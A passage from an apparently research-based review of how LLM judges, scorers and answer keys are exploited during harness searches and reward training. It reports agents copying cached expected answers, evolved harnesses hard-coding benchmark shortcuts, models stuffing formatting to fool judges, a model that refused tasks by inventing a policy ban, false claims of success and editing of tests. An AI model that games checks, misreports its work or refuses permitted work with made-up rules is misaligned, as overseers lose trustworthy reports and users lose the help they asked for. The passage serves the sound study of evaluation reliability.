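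Each round continued from the latest essay, with no weight changes and no selection. The judge's feedback was enough to push the essays towards what it scored highly. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the annotators. On depth, detail and style, the annotators saw little or no improvement after the first round, and sometimes a decline. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge misread the rubric in the same way because they were the same model.

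The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also depended on the conversation history. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay alone, without the earlier exchanges, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was also not statistically significant when the author and judge saw different amounts of the history. It appeared even when both saw only one earlier round, so sharing the same context seems to have mattered more than its length. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human scores recovered in the later rounds.

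These are old models, and a judge in a harness search normally starts each grading call in a new context. That should prevent the inflation that comes from a shared conversation, but not keyword-stuffing, because a judge that consistently gives higher scores to answers with certain terms will still do so in a new context.

### Strategies that follow the evaluator

If agents adapt to a judge's preferences, agents with different judges should come to behave differently. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) looked for such differences without training any model. A DeepSeek-chat agent answered each question using one of 11 prompt strategies, such as working step by step. A judge compared the answer with one produced from a fixed prompt. The agent then used winning strategies more often and losing ones less often.

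Liu measured how far habits from one type of task carried over to another:

$$\gamma_{A\to B} = \frac{\lVert w_{A\to B} - w_B\rVert}{\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

Here w_B is the list of strategy probabilities after practice on task type B alone, and w_{A→B} is the list after practice on A and then B. The task types were text questions and visual questions, and most of the visual questions described the image in words. A value of 0 means that practicing on A first did not change the list, and a value of 1 means that the change was as large as the list itself.

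Average carry-over from text to visual tasks was between 1.06 and 1.18 in four of the eight conditions, and between 0 and 0.19 in the other four. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average was 1.18 in May 2026, but an identical test in June gave exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu attributes this to an unannounced update to the model. However, another test on June 27, through a different service, found strong carry-over again. Because the procedure is partly random, eight exact zeros may be the result of a technical fault, such as the judge returning no usable verdicts, rather than a change in how the model judges.

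When DeepSeek judged its own answers, 97% of the runs showed no carry-over. Liu notes that the judge may have been unable to tell good answers from bad ones, so this result may not be evidence that self-evaluation is safe. In a separate test, the judge's preferences among strategies had almost no correlation with the strategies' accuracy. The strategies also made little difference to the wording, since two answers written with the same strategy were hardly more alike than two written with different ones.

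The audit is therefore weak evidence that evaluators shape an agent's methods, and it does not show that the shifts made the work worse. It better supports recording which judge a search used and when, because if a provider changes the judge mid-search, scores from before and after may not be comparable.

### Exploits of the software around the judge

The code that turns a judge's reply into a score can be wrong even if the judge is right. In one of Wahi's early searches, the goal was to reduce the average difference between a judge's ratings and the reference scores. The optimiser replaced the entire grading rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that contained no ratings, and the parser silently recorded a 3 for every quality.

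The search promoted the empty rubric because the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The real judge tended to give 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores. Suppose that experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.5, but a judge that always answers 3 has an average error of only 0.5. A user can't tell from identical scores which program is best, and the metric doesn't penalise this. A person noticed the problem only when auditing the result.

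A similar fault can also make the search discard a good design. Another rewritten prompt in Wahi's study asked the agent for a list of findings instead of a single structured record. The agent complied and its classifications were right, but the scoring script expected the old format and crashed. Depending on its error handling, the system then either stopped or recorded a pass rate of zero and discarded the prompt. A search that repeatedly hits such faults will learn to avoid certain formats, whether or not they suit the task.

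A more capable judge would not have prevented either fault. Without a rubric, it would still have produced unreadable text, and the parser would still have scored that text as a 3. Testing the judge on well-formed examples would not have exposed this default score, because only unreadable replies triggered it.

### Exploits of the answers

The simplest way for an agent to score well is to copy the expected answers. In some early runs, Wahi's agents could read files in a workspace that still held results from previous evaluations. They listed the directory, opened the old result files, found the expected answer to the current case and copied it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would output the exact string it had found.

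Wahi then deleted the old files, removed the agents' file tools and ran the same suites again.

| Suite | Cases | Pass rate with cached answers | Pass rate in a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
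| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

The gap ranges from 1 of 9 cases to 11 of 17. Removing the tools may also have lowered some of the clean scores, because agents in one baseline kept trying to use the missing tools and a few cases timed out. But the perfect scores were definitely false. The contract suite included a faulty case that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, and the agents were scored as passing it.

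The agents in that example found the answers while doing the task. A harness search can also write answers, or shortcuts to them, into the design itself. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, looked for this in 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, all with fixed weights. They divided each gain on the search tasks into three parts:

$$S(\hat{H}) - S(H_0) = O + T + G$$

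S is the score, H₀ is the original harness and Ĥ is the new one that the search chose. O, for overfitting, is how much the new harness's score drops with its shortcuts disabled. T is the gain from giving the original harness as much computation as the new one uses, for example by running it several times and taking a vote. G is the remainder, which may be a real improvement. An AI agent looked for the shortcuts, and a person reviewed its proposals.

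Of the 25 gains, 21 were statistically significant. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of each gain and extra computation for 14%. The 54% figure is a low estimate, because the audit probably missed some shortcuts or could not disable them separately.

The clearest example involved LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was true but that a stronger result could be proved. The option making this claim was always correct. All three search methods found the pattern independently. Meta-Harness wrote code to detect the wording, SkillOpt (which edits a document of instructions) made the option the agent's default choice, and Lin and colleagues' Agentic Harness Engineering instructed the agent to select it without solving the problem. This last search used Claude Opus 4.8 as both proposer and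 agent. It gained 48.6 points, and Ding and colleagues attributed the entire gain to overfitting.

The held-out questions contained the same pattern, so they did not reveal the shortcut. With one small model, the Meta-Harness design correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that contained the special option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of about 60% would have looked like respectable mathematical ability.

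On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Meta-Harness evolved a harness for the smallest model that grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and reached 100% on the tasks used in the search without ever calling the model. The harness contained a list of where objects usually are and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. Whether this is cheating depends on what the designers wanted. The harness is a good program for ALFWorld, and the evolved harnesses were nearly perfect on held-out tasks too. But its score doesn't measure how well the model can plan, and it would fail in a household with unfamiliar objects or instructions.

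These benchmarks used exact scores, so the search can exploit patterns in the questions even when an answer key replaces the model judge. Overfitting varied a lot by benchmark. On real software issues from SWE-bench, the audit found no shortcuts behind four of the five significant gains. But in two of those four, the new harness did worse than the old one on held-out issues, so a gain with no detected shortcut may still not carry over to new issues.

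### Formatting as an exploit in weight training

The remaining evidence about judges mostly comes from training a model's weights. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found an exploit by accident while comparing 16 training runs. One run trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with GPT-4o judging the answers and supplying the reward. The share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct on a different test, SimpleQA, changed little for about 400 training steps, then rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps.

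The model had started to write longer answers with headings, bold text and bullet points, often with a section of invented "key context", but it had not learned the facts. GPT-4o marked many of these answers correct even though its prompt contained the reference answer. In a check on 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% of all answers contained the reference answer. Of those marked correct, 85% did not contain it. Su's summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the answers marked correct, but in the detailed results it is a share of all answers. Su does not explain why the judged accuracy was 95% during training and 31.3% in this check.

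The judge graded the same SimpleQA answers five times, and its average stayed close to 33.1%, so the error was bias rather than noise.

To test the effect of formatting, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to existing answers without changing their content. The original model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Reformatting the exploiting model's answers lowered its score on HotpotQA from 50.7% to 46.7%, perhaps because its own layout already suited the judge better. The rewriting model may also have corrected some answers, so the test may not isolate the effect of formatting. Rewriting by GPT-5 produced larger gains for the ordinary models, which would fit that explanation, and Su reports no check of the rewritten answers against the references.

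None of the other 15 runs showed the jump, including those with larger models and those that mixed in mathematics. Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and did not see the problem again. But the problem had occurred in only one of 16 runs before the change, so its absence afterward is weak evidence that the short prompt fixed it. A prompt search could find the same weakness much faster, because it would only have to add one sentence asking for headings and context.

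### Judges that reason before scoring

A natural response is to use a judge that reasons about an answer before scoring it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared such judges with judges that score immediately. Like Gao and colleagues in their study of overoptimisation, they used one large model as the "gold" standard, in this case gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, with or without reasoning. They then used these judges to train three other models to answer general requests.

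Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking its reward. The training judge's scores rose towards the maximum of 9, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

Liu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with reasoning judges and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Its gold scores had risen throughout training, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps, which made reasoning judges seem resistant to exploitation. Asked for an essay about habits, the model refused, claiming that a platform policy prohibited essays. It then wrote a line that appeared to mark the end of its response, added an assessment praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The strategy appeared in all 100 examples they inspected.

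The model had found a weakness that the small judge shared with the gold judge. The gold judge kept giving high scores even when its prompt was rewritten to warn about this pattern. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers from two models. On creative writing, the Llama model beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. On difficult technical requests, it won only 39% of the time. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers won 86% of the time on those requests, partly by inventing extra requirements that its own answer met and its opponent's did not.

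Normal validation on a fixed set of examples would not have predicted these outcomes. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, but with a rubric written by the gold judge, scored 89.7. Yet training against the higher-scoring judge led to the familiar fall in gold scores, and training against the reasoning judge did not.

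Reasoning alone was not enough either, as the gold scores fell again when Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. One plausible explanation is that the successful judges were closer copies of the gold judge, so the same outputs fooled both. In that case, the high gold scores mainly show that the final check was too similar to the judge used in training, and they are not evidence of a better judge.

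The experiment gave the model far more chances to find an exploit than a typical harness search does. It ran for up to 1,200 steps, each with about a thousand requests and eight answers per request. A harness search with a few dozen candidates is unlikely to find such an elaborate routine by chance. But its proposer may be a much stronger model that can read the judge's critiques, and a routine like this one would fit in a short prompt.

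### Models that aim at the grader

A model can learn an exploit without any idea that a grader exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, a model's broader tendency to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that always skips difficult tests may have learned only that one trick, whereas a reward-seeking model will change its behavior if it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else.

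The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, tested this by changing a model's beliefs. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Any difference in the copies' behaviour shows whose wishes the model follows. The documents set the grader against the leadership because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that everyone else shared it.

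They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
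| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a test that tempted the model to falsify a report. Højmark and colleagues used preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, as a more neutral measure. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while results for conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

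Training on reward hacking seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow its grader's preferences. Reversing the grader's preference for one style feature shifted the behavior of an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average. In a version that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards, the shift was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the version trained to exploit its rewards.

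A harness search doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't create this tendency, but the model may already have it from earlier training. If the harness or the proposer's instructions describe the rubric, a reward-seeking model can target it, and the search will keep the harness if that raises the score. No one has measured how often this happens in harness searches. The o3 versions were not the ones OpenAI released and had no safety training, so their rates may be higher than those of the models people use.

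### A search that reduced reward hacking

Searches don't always make hacking worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites the harness of a research agent. The agent's task is to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed budget. AIDE² ran for eight days, tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The models' weights did not change.

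The team then tested agents from this lineage on a type of task not used in the search, speeding up GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. An agent could see how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers also measured how much of the speed-up remained when the kernel ran inside code that trains a neural network. They count it as reward hacking when an agent improves the visible measurement without a corresponding improvement in actual use.

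The first agent did this in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The rate was 39% for an agent from the middle of the run, 32% for the final agent, and 39% for a commercial research agent that people had developed over two years. In an appendix, *SpecBench* (2026) reproduces an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang, who all also worked on AIDE². There, 73.8% of optimisations on a set of kernel tasks and 46.8% on a set of algorithm tasks improved the visible measurement but not the real one. This kind of hacking was therefore common in code-improving agents before AIDE².

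The decline most likely came from how AIDE² selected its agents. Each agent could see a public score while it worked, but AIDE² kept or rejected it based on a private score, computed on data the agent never saw. An agent that gamed its public score would tend to return worse solutions and be rejected. The search therefore penalised one form of hacking, although it never measured hacking directly. The private scores also came from measured results rather than a model's opinion, so AIDE² is a poor guide to searches that use an agent as the judge.

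Some of the rewrites may have helped more directly. The final agent's prompt includes a reminder that a private test will score the solution, and that approaches that generalise are preferable. This advice would also apply to kernels. The first agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, which is also the one most likely to have exploited the measurement, whereas the final agent kept developing several approaches. Another new rule penalised suspiciously high scores, but it can't explain the decline because it never changed which solution the agent chose when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs.

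The researchers did not test the rewrites separately, so nobody knows which ones reduced hacking. The final agent might also be better at writing kernels, in which case more of its speed-ups would be real even if it were just as likely to try to exploit a measurement. The fall from 55% to 32% is only a drop from 21 cases to 12, and some of the cases share a kernel. The researchers ran the search two more times but reported hacking rates for only one lineage.

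The search also accepted a patch to one task's scoring program, which had failed every test case if a single case crashed. The patch prevented this and was included in the final agent. The researchers point out that the search fixed a broken evaluation when it might have exploited it. But the fix would also tend to raise the agent's own score, which would favor keeping it whether or not it made the evaluation more accurate. A patch that hid real failures could also have raised the score, and the two could not have been distinguished by score alone.

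## Weak grounding and what the scorer can observe

AIDE² could check its agents against a private score, but most scorers have less evidence. Even a capable and unbiased scorer will make mistakes if the evidence it has doesn't contain the answer.

Suppose the contract reviewer reports in every run that it has saved its memo, but in 20 runs out of 100 the file is missing. A scorer that reads only this report gets the same words each time, so it can do no better than pass every run and be wrong about 20 of them. Given a listing of the folder, even a weak model should judge all 100 correctly.

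More generally, let e stand for everything the scorer knows about a piece of work. Its error rate can't fall below

$$\sum_{e} \min\{P(\text{right}, e),\ P(\text{wrong}, e)\}$$

A scorer does best by choosing the more likely verdict given the evidence it sees, but it will still be wrong whenever the other verdict is correct. In the example, the minimum error rate is 20% with the report and zero with the folder listing. A better model or prompt can bring a scorer closer to this minimum, but only more evidence can lower it.

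### Levels of evidence

| What the scorer sees | What it can settle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | What the agent claims | Whether the claim is true |
| The full transcript | Which commands the agent ran and what replies it received | Effects that no reply displayed |
| The finished artefact | Whether the work has the required features | Whether the work achieves its purpose |
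| Test results | Whether the work behaves correctly on the tested cases | Everything the tests leave out |
| The state of the outside world | Whether the intended change happened | How the agent brought it about |

For the contract reviewer, the artefact is the memo, and a test might compare it with clauses that a lawyer has marked. The most relevant fact about the outside world would be whether the client later lost money on a clause described as safe in the memo. Finding this out could take years, so searches use the other rows instead.

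The agent has a lot of control over both the report and the transcript, because it writes the first and chooses the commands in the second. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes checking programs for agent tasks, treats the transcript as the easiest evidence to fake. An agent can write that it cancelled a booking without doing so, and only the database shows whether it did. *Veritas* therefore instructs its checkers to follow the database when it conflicts with the transcript. In one case from *VeriCUA* (2026), an agent had to record one video but recorded three clips. Two baseline judges passed the run, but a verifier that read the computer's media store found the extra clips.

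The rows run roughly from weak to strong evidence, but later rows don't include all the evidence in earlier ones. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, simulated a customer who wants a hidden list of products and mentions them at planned points in a conversation. They listed ten questions about the shopping assistant's work. An evaluator can answer only two of them from the final cart: whether the assistant bought exactly the right products, and whether any errors it made were missing items or extra ones. The cart doesn't show, for example, whether the assistant invented a product feature. With the transcript alone, an evaluator has to infer the answers to nine of the ten. To judge whether a search failed, the evaluator also needs to know which products the customer had already asked for, and only the full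 record of the simulation contains that.

Some requirements concern the agent's actions, many of which can't be seen in the final state. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), human graders applied 2,586 criteria to a personal assistant's work, and 411 of these were about its actions, such as whether it consulted the required sources.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* measured how much the two kinds of evidence overlap. It used the same model to judge whether computer-using agents had done harm, either from the transcript or by inspecting the files and applications afterwards. Of 127 harmful episodes, both judges caught 66, only the inspecting judge caught 33, only the transcript judge caught 10, and neither caught 18. The inspecting judge missed one deletion because it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. The transcript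 judge was better at spotting agents that obeyed a malicious instruction without changing anything.

A single judge with both kinds of evidence investigated less than it did without the transcript, averaging 12.6 tool calls per episode over 150 episodes, compared with 24.1. It caught 69% of the harmful episodes in this set, while two separate judges caught 77% when a warning from either counted. The two judges also raised more false alarms, flagging 15 of 86 harmless episodes, compared with 6 for the transcript judge alone. These figures are about harm, so they may not carry over to judging the quality of work.

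### The sign-up page experiment

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested the effect of changing only the scorer. An agent edited the wording and steps of a sign-up page to increase sign-ups. A hidden simulator counted how many synthetic visitors signed up (conversions). The count depended on whether the page had a clear button, how large the page was, how many steps sign-up took and how long the text was. The agent had no network route to the simulator.

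In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and a scorer accepted or rejected it. A rejected change was undone. Park and Choi compared three scorers:

- The self-report scorer accepted a change if the agent edited the files and explained why the edit would help.
- The model judge used a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could hurt conversions.
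- The outcome-based gate accepted a change only if the simulator's count went up.

Each scorer controlled three runs of six cycles. The average count at the start was 33.3. The table shows averages over the three runs, and the numbers of cases were calculated from the published rates.

| Scorer | Accepted changes that did not help | Real improvements rejected | Highest conversions | Final conversions |
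|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.56 (10 of 18) | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Model judge | 0.44 (4 of 9) | 37.5% (3 of 8) | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outcome-based gate | 0, by definition | 0, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, so its reports could not be used to tell good changes from bad ones, and the self-report scorer accepted every change. In one run, the agent removed two steps, rewrote the page around a clear button and removed a verification step, which raised conversions from 33 to 104. It then added user testimonials and an email field, all standard advice for such pages. Conversions fell to 91, but the log recorded six improvements for the run.

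The model judge was more selective but erred in both directions. It accepted a styled header with a list of benefits as a clean change, and conversions fell by 23 because the page became heavier. It rejected two rewrites, which would have added 15 and 16 conversions, because it suspected broken links. It accepted 4 of the 10 changes that didn't help and 5 of the 8 that did. With so few verdicts, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

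Park and Choi attribute these errors to missing evidence. The judge could work out the size of the page and the length of the text, but nothing it read showed how much either mattered to the simulated visitors, so some of the missing evidence was background knowledge. A judge that had seen the conversion counts for earlier versions might have learned which changes helped, but the experiment didn't include such a judge.

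The outcome-based gate has zero error by definition, because Park and Choi count an accepted change as an error if the simulator's count did not rise, and the gate accepts a change only if that same count rises. Under this rule, the live page's count also can't fall, so its highest and final figures are equal. The experiment did measure how high the count climbed. The simulator removed chance from the comparison by reusing the same visitors in every cycle of a run. Counts from a real sign-up page are noisy, so the gate would also accept some changes that did not improve the page but raised the count by chance.

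The agent also received the new count from the gate, which could have helped it choose better changes. In three further runs, Park and Choi told the agent only whether the gate had accepted its change. Final conversions averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. The gate's advantage over the other scorers therefore seems to come mostly from which changes it kept, though the individual runs ranged from 92 to 130.

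### The same judge with visible criteria

If missing evidence caused the judge's errors, the errors should disappear when the evidence is available. Park and Choi tested this with a second task, in which success meant meeting five stated requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. Anyone with the files could check all five. The same judge accepted every real improvement, and the share of its accepted changes that did not help fell from 0.44 to 0.00. For self-report, the share was still 0.50, because that scorer never compared the agent's claims with the files.

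An earlier version of the experiment adds a little evidence. When the software cut off part of the judge's input, the judge's error on this second task was 0.17. The error fell to zero once the judge had the full files, the exact changes and its earlier verdicts.

The two tasks differ in more than whether the scorer can see the evidence, though. The second task requires a simpler judgement, because counting words and form fields is much easier than predicting what visitors will do. Its mistakes were also less serious, since a useless change was usually a harmless edit made after the page already met every requirement, whereas on the first task it usually lost conversions.

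The study is a pilot with one agent model and one judge model. Park and Choi recorded their hypotheses before the runs but never froze the plan, and they later changed the definition of an error. The draft plan counted an accepted change as an error only if it had exactly zero effect. By that definition, all three scorers have an error rate of zero on the first task, because every unhelpful change they accepted there made things worse. The new definition is more sensible, but the main result depends on it.

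Park and Choi also chose how the simulated visitors behave. If they had made testimonials raise conversions, the agent and the judge would both have looked better. They defend their choice by citing research on online experiments in which around two-thirds of ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the target measure or made it worse. This research supports the general pattern but not the particular error rates.

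The simulator's count was an imperfect measure of success too. One of the three improvements the judge wrongly rejected was removing email verification, which added 7 conversions. The judge objected that this would only let in more unverified sign-ups, and a real business could refuse the change for that reason. If that rejection counts as correct, the judge turned down 2 of 7 real improvements. The outcome-based gate would have accepted the change. Its evidence came from outside the agent's control, but it measured sign-ups instead of useful customers.

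Park and Choi designed the experiment after watching an agent run a consumer web service for about six weeks. The agent's own reviews accepted all 57 cycles they covered, because the rule rewarded new analysis. Meanwhile, visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. When a separate process began to require real results, the agent switched from writing analysis to releasing changes. This is a single uncontrolled case, but it shows the problem can last for weeks without the loop correcting itself.

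### Coding hacks and false claims of success

Two other studies seem to disagree about whether model judges can be trusted. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that model judges detect cheating on programming problems very well. Agents worked on 154 hard problems in a folder that also contained most of the tests, so they could copy the expected answers or edit the test files. A judge then read the problem and the final code and decided whether the solution was honest. On problems with clear, correct tests, the GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. Tests hidden from the agents added little, and a few solutions that relied on shortcuts passed them too.

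Gabor and colleagues confirmed only 12 hacks among 308 submissions, and their published rates imply that about four of these were on the clear problems. People reviewed mainly the submissions that an automated method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would not appear in the count. GPT-5, the judge, missed two hacks on a problem with a faulty test because it had not seen the tests, and code written to match the faulty one looked like an honest mistake.

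*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports a much worse result for what it calls false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task that it failed. The main data were 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the agent's work by comparing the final database with the expected one. The agents failed 1,730 of the tasks, and in 616 of those failures (36%) they claimed success in the closing message.

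Five models judged a sample of these conversations under several prompts. Advani measured the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. With the whole conversation, Sonnet scored 0.576. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of success, and rated honest admissions of failure as more suspicious than false claims. All five models are now old, so current judges may do better.

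Differences in what the judges could see may explain much of the gap between the two studies. In *EvilGenie*, the judge reads the code that contains the hack, so a list of copied answers is directly visible, much like a missing form field in Park and Choi's second task. In tau2-bench, the failure is a mismatch between the final database and the required one. The judges did not inspect the final database and had to reconstruct it from the conversation. Park and Choi also interpret *EvilGenie* as a case where the transcript or code is enough. The experiments on judges with tools described earlier fit this explanation, since the same models were more accurate when they had access to the final state of the environment.

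Missing evidence probably explains only part of the judges' errors. Advani also gave the judges the full task specification, and Sonnet still scored only 0.632. The transcripts included the replies from the agents' tools, so the judges could read much of what happened. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. The judges' error rate was therefore well above the lowest their evidence allowed, and Advani concludes that they had the information but failed to use it.

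The classifier learned which wording tends to accompany failure, so its success doesn't show that the transcripts contained enough evidence to verify the work. Its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style also changed 20% to 25% of its verdicts, and about the same share of the judges'. A harness search scored by such a classifier could probably learn to avoid wording associated with failure.

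Cheating can also be harder to recognise in larger tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave coding agents tests that no honest solution could pass, so every pass involved cheating. Model judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 50% on tasks with many files, although the agents' transcripts were available in both cases. Gabor and colleagues also expect detection to be harder in larger programs.

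False success made up 3% of failures in tau2-bench's telecom tasks, compared with 45% to 48% in the airline and retail tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state of the system and act on it. This independent checking may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends, but Advani had only one domain of this kind and warns that other differences could explain the gap.

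### When the outside evidence is wrong

Advani's results depend on tau2-bench's checking program, which itself makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 146 airline and banking tasks by removing one step from correct solutions or slightly changing one value. On 89 tasks, the program caught every flawed version. On another 33, it missed at least one and caught 53% on average. On 23 airline tasks, the program checks only the database, which the correct solution leaves unchanged, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

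Errors like these could make Advani's judges look worse than they were, because a judge that correctly doubted a failed conversation would lose credit if the program had marked the conversation a success. But airline tasks were only one of Advani's three domains, so these errors are unlikely to explain the whole result. Other well-known benchmarks have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues report that a year after the release of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues that developers had screened by hand, 26 of its 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

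Human labels can fail in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the production study of prompt searches described earlier, used contract reviewers' decisions as the answer key for most compliance suites. A program converted the reviewers' feedback into labels by searching each record for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the program marked the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.

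One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction's law required, but it was labelled compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses. The judge compared this answer with the label and marked it as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the correct report as an error and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent's score went up, but it became worse at finding real violations.

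A more capable judge that relied on the label would have made the same mistake, and an exact comparison program would have made it every time. Held-out cases might not have exposed the mistake either, because the same program produced their labels. Comparing each label with the reviewer's comment could have revealed the contradiction before the search began.

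## Changing the scorer while the search runs

Most of the searches described so far kept the same scorer from start to finish, but some newer systems revise it as they go.

A fixed scorer can stop being useful once every design satisfies it. Suppose the contract reviewer's early memos often leave out the termination clause, and the scorer checks for it. Once every candidate's memos include the clause, the check no longer helps the search choose between candidates. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a search for an agent that writes scientific papers. The model reviewer never changed, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the agent's validation papers.

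The agent's mistakes also change as it improves. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weak agent may fail in obvious ways, while a stronger one may produce plausible work whose errors take closer inspection to find. A scorer that was good enough at the start may therefore miss most of the errors that remain later.

Revising the scorer creates a different problem, because the old and new scores are not comparable. Suppose the old scorer gave design C 90%, and the new scorer, which also checks for missing clauses, gives design D 80%. D could easily be the better design, but a search that compares these scores will keep building on C. If the new scorer is instead more lenient, new designs will look like improvements even when they are not. The search has to grade C again with the new scorer or stop using its old score.

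### An outer loop that can rewrite its evaluator

Seong and colleagues propose a very general version of this idea. Their Harness Evolution Loop becomes an inner loop, and an outer loop edits it. The outer loop looks for

$$\Lambda^{*} = \arg\max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[\,S(t, \Lambda, K)\,]$$

The blueprint Λ consists of the worker, its starting harness, the evaluator and the agent that edits the harness. S is the best score that the inner loop returns after K rounds on a training task t. The outer loop may rewrite the evaluator's prompt, including what evidence it requires, and the scoring function, including its thresholds. It then keeps the blueprint with the highest average S, even though each blueprint's S comes from its own evaluator.

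Suppose one blueprint's evaluator opens the folder and compares every quotation with the contract. After K rounds, the worker passes 15 of 20 training tasks. Another blueprint's evaluator accepts the worker's statement that it has checked the quotations, and its worker passes 19 of 20, although the memos are no better. The outer loop will keep the second blueprint because it has the higher score.

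If a scorer gives every memo the same bonus, the bonus cancels out only when that scorer grades every design. Here different scorers grade the blueprints being compared, so the outer loop can raise a blueprint's score by making its scorer more generous. This may take only one added sentence in a prompt, which is easier than building a better agent.

Testing the chosen blueprint on new tasks would not necessarily expose the problem. Seong and colleagues propose measuring the pass rate on unseen tasks, the number of rounds needed to reach a target, and how much that number varies. If the rewritten evaluator also decides what passes in these tests, a blueprint with a very lenient evaluator will look ideal on all three measures. A simple solution is to score each blueprint's final harness with a fixed evaluator outside Λ. The outer loop could still exploit that evaluator's mistakes, but it would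 gain nothing by making its own evaluator more lenient. Without experiments, it is unclear how often the problem would occur.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (Iacob et al., June 2026) improves agents and their scorers in the same search. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do, an idea the system applies to agents and scorers.

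Each candidate is a folder of code that contains agents for the task, agents that score work, and a meta-agent that edits the folder to make new candidates. The search handles its scorers as follows:

1. It freezes one scorer for a period called an epoch, and that scorer grades every candidate's work.
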